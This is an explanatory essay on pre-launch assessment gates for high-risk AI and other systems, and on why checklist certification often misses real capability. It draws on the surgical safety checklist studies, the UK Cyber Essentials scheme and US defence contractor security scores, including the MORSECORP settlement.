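# Pre-Deployment Assessment Gates for High-Risk AI Systems, and Why Checklist Certification Can Miss Real Capability

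## What a pre-launch gate checks and what a pass can show

A pre-deployment gate is a decision point that allows an AI system to launch only if it meets stated conditions. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, a government department that automates benefit decisions and a company that trains a large language model may each use one, under names such as impact assessment or release review. Most attention goes to high-risk systems, which a law or policy subjects to extra duties because errors could harm health, safety or rights. Laws and policies differ on which systems count as high-risk.

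The conditions mostly concern controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a login check, a human reviewer or a content filter. The gate's reviewers can rarely watch every control at work, so they rely on forms, and a form can be complete while the control is missing, broken or ignored. A false pass is a pass given to an organisation or system that does not meet the requirement.

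### A triage model arrives at the gate

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads emergency department intake notes and ranks waiting patients by urgency. The review starts by setting its scope, meaning the systems, versions and uses it covers. Here the scope might be version 2.3 of the model, used in one department to rank adult patients, with a nurse able to overrule the ranking. A pass would then not cover use with children.

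Next the hospital classifies the risk. A bad ranking can leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room, so the model belongs in the top tier, which can bring legal duties in the European Union. A chatbot that answers questions about parking does not belong there. Many buyers skip this step. In SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*, Matt Honea, security chief at the AI vendor Hippocratic AI, recalls seeing the same 300-question form go to the maker of a marketing chatbot and the maker of a clinical decision tool. His complaint is fair, even though vendors have an interest in shorter forms, because a reviewer who asks every vendor every question has less time for the answers that matter.

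The list of requirements comes next. When tested on the hospital's own past cases, the model must place no more than a stated share of critically ill patients low in the queue. A nurse must be able to overrule any ranking. The system must log each ranking with the model version that produced it. Staff must sign in with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone. The department must be able to sort patients by hand if ransomware takes the computers down. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them; many gangs also steal copies and threaten to publish them.

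A gate can go wrong because its checklist leaves something out. For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read AI governance frameworks from the US standards institute NIST, the UK's data protection regulator and the European Commission line by line. They logged 136 "concerns", places where an organisation that followed the text as written could end up insecure. That count depends a good deal on who is counting, and the researchers acknowledge that two of the three frameworks were designed to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI, not to impose strict security controls. Still, organisations do use the frameworks as security guides. A hospital that copied its checklist from one of them could answer every question truthfully and still have a vulnerability that the framework missed.

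### Four grades of evidence

The vendor and the hospital submit four grades of evidence for each requirement. One requirement, for example, is that the nurse can overrule the model.

The control is *claimed* when the vendor ticks "yes" or writes a paragraph about human oversight. It is *documented* when there is a record such as a written procedure, a screenshot of the override button, or a training attendance register. It is *observed in place* when a reviewer goes to the department and watches a nurse overrule a ranking on the installed system. It is *tested* when somebody tries it under realistic or hostile conditions. For example, the reviewer could slip wrong rankings into the queue on a busy night shift, with actors as patients, and count how many the nurses catch. For the login, the equivalent test is to hire someone to try to break in with a stolen password. A control is demonstrated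 when someone has seen it work under conditions like those of real use.

The override shows why the distinction matters. Even if the button exists, staff have been trained, and a reviewer has watched a nurse press it on request, it may be that nobody ever presses it at three in the morning with forty people waiting, and only the test would reveal that.

Honea's rule is that an assessor should ask only for things the vendor can answer with an artefact, such as a log, a configuration file or an evaluation report. He writes in SecurityWeek that free-text answers are "creative writing", because a vendor with a mature programme and a vendor with a good technical writer submit the same essay. Following the rule raises the evidence above the claimed grade. It may not raise it above the documented grade, because even a genuine log of overrides omits the rankings that a nurse should have overruled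 but didn't.

Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2025), in *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2*, use eleven cases from other industries to identify three types of failure, which fit these grades fairly well. In institutional failures, leaders never committed to compliance or set the necessary policies. In procedural failures, the procedures and training do not match the policy. In performance failures, staff do not follow the process or an automated system does not work as intended. A reviewer reading documents can catch a missing policy and, with some care, a procedure that contradicts a policy, but she has to look at the work itself to catch a performance failure.

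Higher-grade evidence also tends to have narrower coverage. Testing one login on one afternoon gives strong evidence about that login, while paper records may give weak evidence about every login in the building. A sensible reviewer uses both and reserves direct testing, which takes more effort, for the controls whose failure would do the most harm.

So far, "real capability" has meant what an organisation can do to control its system, but it can also mean what a model can do. The hospital passes by showing that its nurses can catch bad rankings, whereas a developer of a general-purpose model may pass by showing that an ability is absent, for example that the model cannot give useful help with a cyberattack. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation, and it depends on elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated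 attempts. If the hospital tests its nurses carelessly, it may pass unfairly, but someone must still have seen them succeed at something. A developer that tests carelessly for a dangerous ability finds nothing, which counts as a pass.

### Who decides, and for how long

In a self-assessment, the organisation being assessed judges the evidence; here that could be the vendor or the hospital's own project team. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of the organisation and its customers judges it. In certification, a body issues a certificate that a product or organisation meets a published standard, but the certificate alone rarely shows whether the certifier ran tests or read a questionnaire. Many gates add an attestation, a signed statement that requirements are met. Having to sign makes lying riskier, but it doesn't stop a manager from signing in good faith for a control she has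 never looked at.

The decision is a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass might let the hospital run the triage model for three months while nurses sort patients as before, without seeing its ranking, provided the project team reports the comparison by a fixed date. Without a date and a named owner, a conditional pass easily becomes a full pass that nobody approved. A fail keeps the model out of the department until the vendor has fixed the problems and the reviewer has reassessed it.

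Honea suggests in SecurityWeek that assessors should cut any question where even the worst answer would not change the decision. This is mostly good advice, but a signed answer that did not affect the launch decision can matter a great deal after an accident, when people want to know who knew what.

A pass should also expire, perhaps after a year. It should end sooner if there is a new model version, a rewritten prompt, a different cut-off for "urgent", a second department, a new group of patients, or a serious incident. This is harder with AI systems than with most products, because a supplier can change the model overnight without any visible change on the hospital's screens.

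### How many passes are genuine

A hypothetical example shows how much the grade of evidence matters. Out of 100 organisations, 30 have a certain control and 70 do not, and all of them fill in a self-declaration. Of those with the control, 95% pass, because a few make mistakes on the form. Of those without it, 80% also pass, through optimism, misunderstanding or dishonesty. If a test replaces the declaration, the pass rate stays at 95% for organisations with the control but falls to 10% for those without it.

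| | Self-declaration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Have the control and pass | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Lack the control and pass (false passes) | 56 | 7 |
| All passes | 84.5 | 35.5 |
| Share of passes that are genuine | 34% | 80% |

An organisation picked at random has a 30% chance of having the control. If it passes the self-declaration, the chance rises to 34%, so a customer learns almost nothing from the pass about whether the control is in place.

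If *b* is the share of organisations that have the control, *s* the pass rate among them and *f* the pass rate among the rest, the share of passes that are genuine is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). For a given *b*, this share depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*. An organisation that has the control is about 1.2 times as likely to pass as one that lacks it when the gate uses the declaration, and 9.5 times as likely when it uses the test.

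Under the formula, the share of passes that are genuine also depends on how many applicants had the control to begin with. If 80 of the 100 organisations had it, the same nearly useless declaration would yield passes that are 83% genuine. A scheme whose certificate holders turn out to be sound may therefore just have had sound applicants, and its owner cannot credit the assessment without knowing how many unsound applicants it rejected.

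Under self-declaration, 14 organisations without the control fail, and many of them will be the ones that answered honestly. A harsh test also fails organisations that deserve to pass. If it failed six of the 30 organisations that have the control, the share of passes that are genuine would fall to 77%.

### A checklist that worked, and one that hospitals may only have filled in

Checklists may still be useful. A surgical checklist seemed to save lives in one study but made no clear difference in a much larger one, and surgeons have argued about it for more than fifteen years.

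The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that antibiotics were given on time, introduce themselves by name, and count the sponges. The pause before the incision is a small gate, though not a launch gate, because the checklist covers one operation at a time.

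Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 after. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator leading the project, support from management, a full-time data collector, feedback on its weaknesses, and a visit from the study's leaders.

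The team also measured whether people followed the checklist. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, with data collectors watching 37.5% of the operations directly. But changes in these steps don't fully explain the changes in outcomes. At one hospital the share was 94% both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings and introductions, which nobody could measure, may have caused the drop. Something else may have changed, or people may have performed better because they knew they were in a study. It is hard to tell from a before-and-after design without a comparison group.

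From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months after, excluding the three months on either side of the start date. It covered 101 hospitals and more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.07, or 0.13 with more adjustments). Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Reported checklist use was 92% in spring 2010 and never below 98% after that.

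Critics first questioned the reported use of the checklist. Lucian Leape of Harvard, whose editorial appeared alongside the study, thought the most likely explanation was that the checklist "was not actually used", as quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. He pointed to a British study in which observers found compliance of 55% with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it. Bryce Taylor, who had helped to lead the Toronto arm of the 2009 study, and three colleagues objected in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited Ontario's figures. Atul Gawande, senior author of the 2009 study, compared the Ontario study in *When checklists work and when they don’t* to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He also blamed a rollout without team training. The record on training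 is mixed, as 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme, but the province required no formal team training.

The two sides also disagreed about statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real effect. Gawande called the Ontario study underpowered. Urbach and colleagues had already written that, with over 200,000 procedures, low power could not explain their failure to reproduce the earlier results. In The Health Care Blog's *Why Bad Research Makes It into Good Medical Journals* (2014), medical student Josh Herigon calculated that the study's power was about 40%, against the usual target of 80%, because deaths were so rare that even a huge sample contained few.

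Both sides are right, but about effects of different sizes. Herigon's 40% is the chance of detecting a fall in deaths as small as Ontario's, which was about 9%. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That excludes a benefit close to the near-halving of 2009, at least for the checklist as Ontario introduced it. It doesn't exclude a smaller benefit that would still be worth having, since a fall of 0.06 percentage points across the province comes to about 60 deaths a quarter. Taylor and his co-authors also suspected that the large volume of low-risk day surgery had hidden a real effect. But among inpatients alone, deaths fell by a similar proportion, from 1.71% to 1.58%, and that fall was not significant either.

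Later that year, Urbach's group complained in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that few of their critics had considered the simplest possibility, that the checklist does not do much. Many of its items had been standard practice in North America for years. They had a point, but their own data could not settle it. The data showed only what Ontario hospitals had documented about the checklist and included no observations of its use, so nobody could tell whether the checklist was ineffective or staff were not using it.

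Later evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the effort around the checklist matters. In a 2019 *BMJ* debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Gawande and Alex Haynes cited Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 39% alongside a carefully supported rollout, and South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a coaching and team-training programme. Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick replied that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals that finish a voluntary programme differ from those that don't. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. The Scottish checklist was also part of a national safety programme.

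It is easier to measure how far checklist records differ from what happens in the operating room than to measure the checklist's effect on deaths. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' electronic records with recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room, where a nurse ticks off the items on a screen and a system captures video and sound. According to the records, the teams had completed 89% of the items. According to the video, they had completed 47%. Both sources show that the first two pauses took place every time, so the teams stopped as required but then skipped about half of the checks. The researchers counted an item only if someone spoke it aloud at the right moment, so a silent check scored as a miss, and one room is a small sample. However, the staff had all consented to the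 recording, which if anything should have made them more careful.

Ontario Health's *Surgical Safety Checklist Completion* still publishes the province's completion rate, which was 99.5% for the first half of 2025. Hospitals report the data themselves, and results are given for only 18 hospital sites. The provincial average has been between 98.4% and 99.7% in every half-year since 2019. With all hospitals so close to 100%, the ministry cannot use the rate to find operating rooms where the team stops for forty seconds and skips half the checklist.

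## Cyber Essentials, the UK's basic security certificate

Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security certificate, is the strongest case for a short checklist because it mostly covers conditions that can be checked later. An assessor can still find a computer that has missed a security update, whereas a surgical team's spoken checks leave no trace once the patient has gone.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) run the scheme, which dates from 2014, through a company called IASME. IASME licenses more than 340 certification bodies to assess applicants. Suppliers must hold the certificate for certain central government contracts, notably those that involve personal information, so it works as a gate for them. The assessment covers an organisation's computers, not a single product.

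The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out the current requirements under five headings. Firewalls must block unauthenticated connections from the internet. Secure configuration means removing default passwords, unused accounts and unneeded software. Security update management means fixing known flaws quickly. User access control limits each account to what its owner needs, and includes multi-factor authentication. Malware protection keeps malicious or unapproved software from running.

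The list can be this short because its designers had one attacker in mind, somebody on the internet with publicly known tools. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) repeats the NCSC's comparison of this attacker to a thief who tries your front door to see if it's unlocked. Outside experts suggested many more controls, but the NCSC kept the original five. It recalls judging each suggestion by whether it would make a tangible difference against that attacker, knowing that every addition would make certification harder and more expensive.

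### One rule at two levels

Under the rules on security updates, for example, an organisation must install a fix within 14 days of its release if the vendor calls the flaw critical or high-risk, if the flaw scores 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale, or if the vendor gives no severity. The organisation must also remove software that its maker no longer supports, or move it to a part of the network with no internet traffic.

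At the basic level, the applicant completes an online questionnaire, a board member approves the answers, and an assessor at a certification body reviews them. The government calls this a verified self-assessment. IASME's *Cyber Essentials Self-Assessment Preparation Booklet* (2026) contains the current question set, named Danzell. Applicants answer yes or no to whether they install all high-risk or critical updates within 14 days, first for operating systems, routers and firewalls (A6.4) and then for applications (A6.5). They also list their operating systems, browsers and office software with version numbers, so the assessor can refuse a certificate if the list includes Windows 7. But she can't tell from the answers that one laptop has gone months without the restart it needs to finish updating, and the board member who approved them probably doesn't know either.

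The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, might find that laptop. Under NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Plus Test Specification v3.2*, from April 2025, the assessor scans the organisation's internet addresses from outside, then runs a scanner with login access on a sample of computers and servers. The whole assessment fails if any sampled machine is missing a fix for a serious flaw that has been available for more than 14 days. The assessor also checks malware protection, for example by emailing test files to see whether a user can open them, and tests MFA on at least one ordinary and one administrator account for every cloud service.

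Whether the assessor finds an out-of-date laptop depends on the sample. If ten of a firm's 200 laptops have missed an update, a random sample of ten will contain none of them about 59% of the time. If updates have stopped on half the laptops, the sample will almost certainly include one. Plus is therefore good at detecting a broken update process but much less good at detecting a few out-of-date laptops, even though an attacker may need only one of them.

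IASME's *Important Update* (2026) reports that when Plus tests found missing updates, a small number of organisations installed them only on the sampled devices and then passed. For assessments opened after 26 April 2026, a retest covers a new random sample as well as the old one, and an organisation that fails a second time also loses its basic certificate.

Applicants also may no longer change their questionnaire answers in response to the Plus results. This rule is valuable because a firm that passes the questionnaire and then fails the scan provides direct evidence of a false pass at the basic level, which would be lost if the firm could change its answers. There should be plenty of such evidence. According to DSIT, 31,294 organisations certified in the year to February 2024 and 9,905 of them also passed Plus, for a total of 41,199 certificates. TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials update could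 put your public sector contracts at risk* gives a newer figure of around 50,000 organisations a year, though that may be a count of certificates.

### Questions with a wrong answer

Since the April 2026 changes, a "no" to either update question fails the assessment, however good the other answers are. As IASME's *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme* explains, the scheme already required MFA, but an organisation now fails automatically if a cloud service offers it and the organisation has not switched it on, even where it costs extra. The requirement covers every user, not just administrators. Organisations that had opened an assessment by 26 April had six months to finish under the old marking, so the last certificates issued that way should expire by late October 2027.

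The update rule is an excellent illustration of Honea's advice to drop any question whose worst answer would not change the decision. It also contains a number, so the applicant and the assessor can't honestly disagree about what "prompt" means. A scanner can check it, so the assessor can easily move from the claimed grade of evidence to an observation of the machine itself. The scheme has only five headings, so an assessor can test something under most of them in one visit. Not every question is this good. For example, applicants still have to explain in free text how they encourage staff to choose strong passwords.

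Software makers also help by publishing their products' flaws and the fixes for them, so a scanner can check for problems that somebody has already found. A hospital assessing a triage model has no such list of the model's known faults, so it could copy the format of Cyber Essentials and still not know which five controls to require.

### Do the five controls stop attacks?

*Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015) assessed what the five controls would do about 200 vulnerabilities drawn at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014. It included only vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely with readily available tools. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the list to the 137 that applied to at least one of four small firms the researchers had studied: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web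 developer and a hotel business.

| | All 200 vulnerabilities | The 137 that applied to the four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partly mitigated | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| Not mitigated | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

For 59 of the 61 partly mitigated flaws, the firm would have to wait for a vendor to release a fix. The eight failures were faults in hardware or software that no update could repair. Updates helped with 87.5% of the flaws, compared with 10% for anti-malware software.

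DSIT wrongly cites the 2015 study as showing that the controls mitigated 99% of the 200 vulnerabilities. The 99% refers to flaws found in the four firms' networks and includes those that were only partially mitigated. The controls would block about two thirds of the 200 outright.

In both studies, the researchers examined the firms' systems, interviewed staff and worked out the effect of each control on paper, with two people checking each judgement. They didn't test the controls with attacks, because small firms rarely have a spare network to experiment on. They also assumed that the firms would follow the rules almost perfectly. Such and colleagues acknowledge that whether certified firms really do so is a "lingering question", and that question matters most for a certificate.

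Their finding that none of the flaws would be mitigated without the controls also needs care, because the comparison is with a firm that has no security measures, and real uncertified firms have some. The hotel business, for example, already had automatic updates and antivirus software on its office computers.

The evidence from real breaches is less clear-cut. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 45 breaches from a security company's incident reports. They drew each breach as a tree of events and marked the points where a control could have stopped the attack. In one ransomware attack by the Black Basta gang, the intruders got in through either a phishing email or a flaw in a Windows scripting tool; the incident report did not establish which. Secure configuration, malware protection or an update might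 have stopped them there. Once inside, they created accounts and connected to a remote desktop, which access control and a firewall could have prevented.

Across the 45 cases, the five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start. Once an attacker was inside, organisations often also needed backups, logging and monitoring, and staff who recognise a suspicious email. It is easier to identify what would have stopped an attack in hindsight, and a collection of successful breaches cannot show how many attacks the controls prevent. Still, the result matches the paper exercise's main finding that these controls are sensible to have.

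### What the government's evaluation measured

A certificate can be poor even if the controls it requires are good. For the 2024 evaluation of Cyber Essentials, DSIT hired Pye Tait Consulting, which surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never had one. It also interviewed 33 of the certificate holders and wrote three case studies.

Most of the resulting percentages measure beliefs. Among the organisations with current or lapsed certificates, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, although only 28% were "very" confident. Some 85% believed that the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, and 91% that it had made them more confident of being protected in an attack. However, organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high understanding and confidence, which the evaluators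 attributed to overconfidence. They may be right, but a survey of confidence doesn't measure whether a firm is safe, so the certified organisations may be overconfident too.

The evaluation did not measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer successful attacks. It gives the reasonable explanation that attacks on any one organisation may be rare and that victims often keep quiet. The certified and uncertified groups were hard to compare in any case. Certified organisations received the survey by email from their certification bodies, which earn fees from the scheme and may not all have passed it on. The researchers telephoned uncertified organisations, and 6% of those they called took part.

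However, certificate holders in the survey thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. If so, the certificate mostly records good security that already existed. But they may be overestimating themselves, since some admitted in interviews that certification had revealed gaps they hadn't known about.

### Where the 92% comes from

The scheme's best-known statistic is that organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place" make 92% fewer insurance claims, according to the government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*. Feryal Clark gave the same figure as cybersecurity minister, in a speech that SC Media UK reported. The NCSC's page about the scheme's first decade attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, but says that organisations with *certification* are 92% less likely to claim. The NCSC's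 wording is better, because an insurer knows who holds a certificate but not whose controls are working.

According to CyberSmart's *Insurance Cover*, the free policy is worth up to £25,000 and goes to UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million that certify the whole organisation and opt in. The 92% figure compares certified organisations with uncertified ones. For an earlier version of the statistic, 80% fewer claims in 2022, DSIT specifies that the uncertified organisations held the same insurance policy. If that is also true of the 92% figure, they presumably paid for cover that the certified organisations received free. People who buy insurance may expect to need it, and they are less likely to forget they have it.

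The larger worry is that careful firms choose to certify. Suppose there are only two kinds of firm, careful and careless, and the certificate has no effect. The invented cases below show how large a gap in claims would still appear, and how much the certificate itself would then have to reduce claims to bring the total gap to 92%.

| Careful firms claim | Careful among certified | Careful among uncertified | Gap from selection alone | Cut still needed from the certificate |
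|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third as often | 80% | 40% | 36% | 87% |
| A tenth as often | 90% | 30% | 74% | 69% |
| A twentieth as often | 98% | 20% | 91% | 6% |

Selection can therefore produce a very large gap, but in this model it produces the whole 92% only if careful firms claim at most 8% as often as careless ones and more than nine in ten certified firms are careful. For example, if careful firms claim a twentieth as often, the model produces the full gap when 99% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified ones are careful. Such a clean split seems extreme, particularly as 35% of the certificate holders in DSIT's survey gave a government contract as their main reason for first certifying. Certification probably has some real effect, but nobody could estimate its size from the headline figure.

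SC Media UK also quotes Clark as saying that organisations which require their third parties to get Cyber Essentials have fewer third-party incidents. This claim is less open to the objection about self-selection, because these suppliers were told to certify rather than volunteering as ordinary applicants do. But she gives no figure in the quotation, and organisations that require certification may also be stricter with their suppliers in other ways.

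How much selection matters depends on the decision being made. A minister who wants to know whether more certificates would mean fewer attacks needs the effect of certification, and the 92% figure overstates it if careful firms are more likely to get certified. Selection matters less to a buyer choosing between two suppliers. If certified firms do have fewer incidents, it makes little difference to her whether certification made them careful or they were careful already. Selection matters more once she requires a certificate from every supplier, because careless firms then have a reason to get one too.

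### What the certificate leaves out

The overview page also says the scheme helps against "almost all cyber threats", which goes further than the scheme's own documents. DSIT's evaluation states that Cyber Essentials does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. The tests by Such and colleagues did not cover dishonest insiders or staff tricked into giving access away. The 2026 requirements exclude custom-built parts of web applications and attacks that work only within range of the office wifi.

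Cyber Essentials still doesn't require backups, because its requirements are designed to keep attackers out. The NCSC highly recommends backups, and this year it moved that advice nearer the front of the requirements, but a firm with no copy of its data can still pass. Such a firm would have few ways to recover its data if ransomware got through.

A certificate also reflects an organisation's controls on only one day. Organisations renew it annually, while the update rule sets a 14-day deadline, so a firm could fall behind many times between assessments. From April 2026 the director who signs must acknowledge a duty to keep the controls working all year. This attestation may make directors more careful, but it adds no further test.

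A firm may certify only part of itself if a firewall or similar barrier separates that part from the rest. It can't leave out staff laptops or cloud services. It must now justify any exclusion to the assessor, and anyone can look up a description of what the certificate covers. The description of what the firm left out is private, so a customer whose records sit on an old server in the excluded part would have to infer that from what the public description omits.

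## Security scores reported by US defence contractors

American defence contractors report a numerical security score to their government, whereas Cyber Essentials gives a pass or a fail. The score is based on a much longer list of requirements, and for years most contractors calculated their own.

The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has required contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to meet 110 security requirements since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. CUI is government material that is sensitive but not secret, such as many engineering drawings. The requirements come from NIST's Special Publication 800-171 and range from limiting failed logins to escorting visitors. About 200,000 companies supply the department, roughly three quarters of them small businesses,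 but many never handle CUI.

### From 110 down to −203

A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each requirement it does not meet. Under the department's scoring method, it subtracts five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of controlled unclassified information (CUI), three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect.

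Of the 110 requirements, 44 can lose a firm five points each, 14 can lose it three and 51 can lose it one. The remaining requirement is a written system security plan, which describes the network and how the firm meets each requirement. It carries no points because an assessor has nothing to score without a plan. A firm that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 220 + 42 + 51 = 313 points and score −203.

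Partial work earns almost nothing. A control that is nearly finished, or due next month, counts as missing. The exceptions are multi-factor authentication and encryption, where a firm that has done part of the job loses three points instead of five. Here is an invented engineering firm that meets every requirement except five:

| Requirement | What the firm does | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Uses it for remote and administrator logins only | 3 |
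| Federally validated encryption | Encrypts CUI with a product that lacks validation | 3 |
| Vulnerability scanning | Never scans | 5 |
| Testing the incident response plan | Has a plan, never rehearses it | 1 |
| Limiting failed logins | Sets no limit | 1 |

The firm's score is 110 − 13 = 97. If the office manager who fills in the form mistakes the antivirus program's weekly sweep for a vulnerability scan, and thinks multi-factor authentication is done because the administrators have it, the firm would report 105 without anyone knowingly lying.

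The firm enters its total in a government database, where contracting officers can see it but not the 110 judgements behind it. The scoring method assigns "low" confidence to a self-generated score. Before the certification programme described below, the rules required a contractor to have a score on file but set no minimum, so a poor score did not automatically disqualify it. But a poor score was in effect a written admission that the firm was not doing what its contract required, which gave firms a reason to score themselves generously.

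### MORSECORP's 246 points

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, six points below the maximum. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* gives the facts that MORSECORP later admitted. The law firm Alston & Bird adds exact dates and reports that the consultant found only 22% of the controls in place.

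Twenty-two per cent of 110 is about 24 controls, which leaves 86 missing. To lose 252 points on 86 controls, a firm must fail at least 35 of the 44 that carry the heaviest deduction. MORSECORP's failures therefore went well beyond lesser controls such as rehearsing plans and keeping visitor logs. The company admitted this in language that closely follows the scoring method's definitions of five-point and three-point gaps.

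MORSECORP also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021. Alston & Bird say this gap ended on 21 January, the day MORSECORP submitted its score of 104. For more than four years, MORSECORP also used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met the required federal security standard.

MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the database for more than ten months after the consultant's report. In June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its security, the company entered a new score of 57 from a third party. Its third-party score rose to 82 in October 2023 and 110 in May 2024. The company thus met every requirement less than two years after the consultant's report, having claimed in 2021 to meet almost all of them.

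The company agreed to pay $4.6 million in a settlement announced in March 2025. The Justice Department alleged that the company knew it was not complying. The admitted facts do not include how the company arrived at 104, and somebody may have misread many of the requirements in 2021. That explanation is much weaker after July 2022, when the company had the real score from its own consultant.

MORSECORP hired that consultant, whose verdict was very harsh. A firm that commissions a private review usually wants to find its weak points, so the reviewer has little reason to be lenient. The arrangement was weak because only MORSECORP received the result, and it could decide whether to pass it on.

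### How a whistleblower made the score expensive

The case began with a whistleblower. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The MORSECORP whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement.

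A signed statement does little if the only people who could contradict it depend on the signatory for their salaries. A reward that may exceed several years' pay gives at least one person inside the firm who knows the real score a strong reason to speak up. Neither the surgical checklist nor Cyber Essentials offers a comparable incentive.

Such cases can arise without an insider. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running log kept by a compliance software company, the Alabama contractor LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over similar allegations. Government assessors had scored its security at −170. The Justice Department's announcement named no whistleblower.

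Secureframe also relays a US Small Business Administration (SBA) estimate that the self-assessment route costs a contractor about $388,600, which presumably includes much of the security work. A firm that avoided this whole cost, and expected to pay what LOGZONE paid if caught, would expect to save money unless its chance of being caught was above 77%. With MORSECORP's settlement, the break-even chance is about 8%. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the cost of doing the work afterwards, and damages depend on what a firm has billed. Still, it suggests that the Act may deter companies with large contracts far more than it deters small ones.

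Settlements also come late and cannot recover stolen information. MORSECORP held defence information for about five years with important controls missing. Lawyers pursue the worst cases they can prove, so two scores below −100 are very weak evidence about the other contractors.

### What the inspector general found at contractors

A 2019 audit by the department's inspector general examined contractors directly and found that they did not consistently implement the required protections. Some lacked multi-factor authentication, some did not enforce strong passwords, and some left known vulnerabilities unfixed. The department's contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors had implemented the protections. The auditors chose which contractors to visit instead of drawing a random sample, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how common these failures were among all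 contractors.

People who sell assessments make stronger claims. Eric Rockwell, who runs an assessment firm, told CRN that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score" (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). That cannot be literally true, since even MORSECORP claimed only 104.

*Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cites a 2025 CyberSheath report in which only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit. CyberSheath sells audit preparation services, so it gains from alarming results. Like the confidence figures in the Cyber Essentials survey, the 1% measures only how firms feel. Neither claim gives a usable rate of false scores, and nobody seems to have published one from a random sample.

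### A certificate in place of a self-reported number

In response to the 2019 audit, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The programme added few new security duties. Its purpose was to find out whether contractors were meeting the duties they already had. After complaints about complexity and cost, the department simplified it, and the final version has three levels, which GAO sets out as follows:

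| Level | Information handled | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related CUI, an outside organisation, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

At Levels 2 and 3 the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies. The outside organisations are private companies called CMMC third-party assessment organisations, or C3PAOs. Their assessors break the 110 requirements into hundreds of smaller objectives, then examine documents, interview staff and test controls. The best of this evidence falls into the observed and tested grades. A self-assessor is supposed to work through the same objectives, but no outsider asks to see evidence such as scan results.

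CMMC also made eligibility for some contracts depend on the score. At Level 2, a firm can get a conditional pass with a score of at least 88 if its gaps are mostly minor and it closes them within 180 days. A firm that scores below 88 cannot win a contract that requires the certificate.

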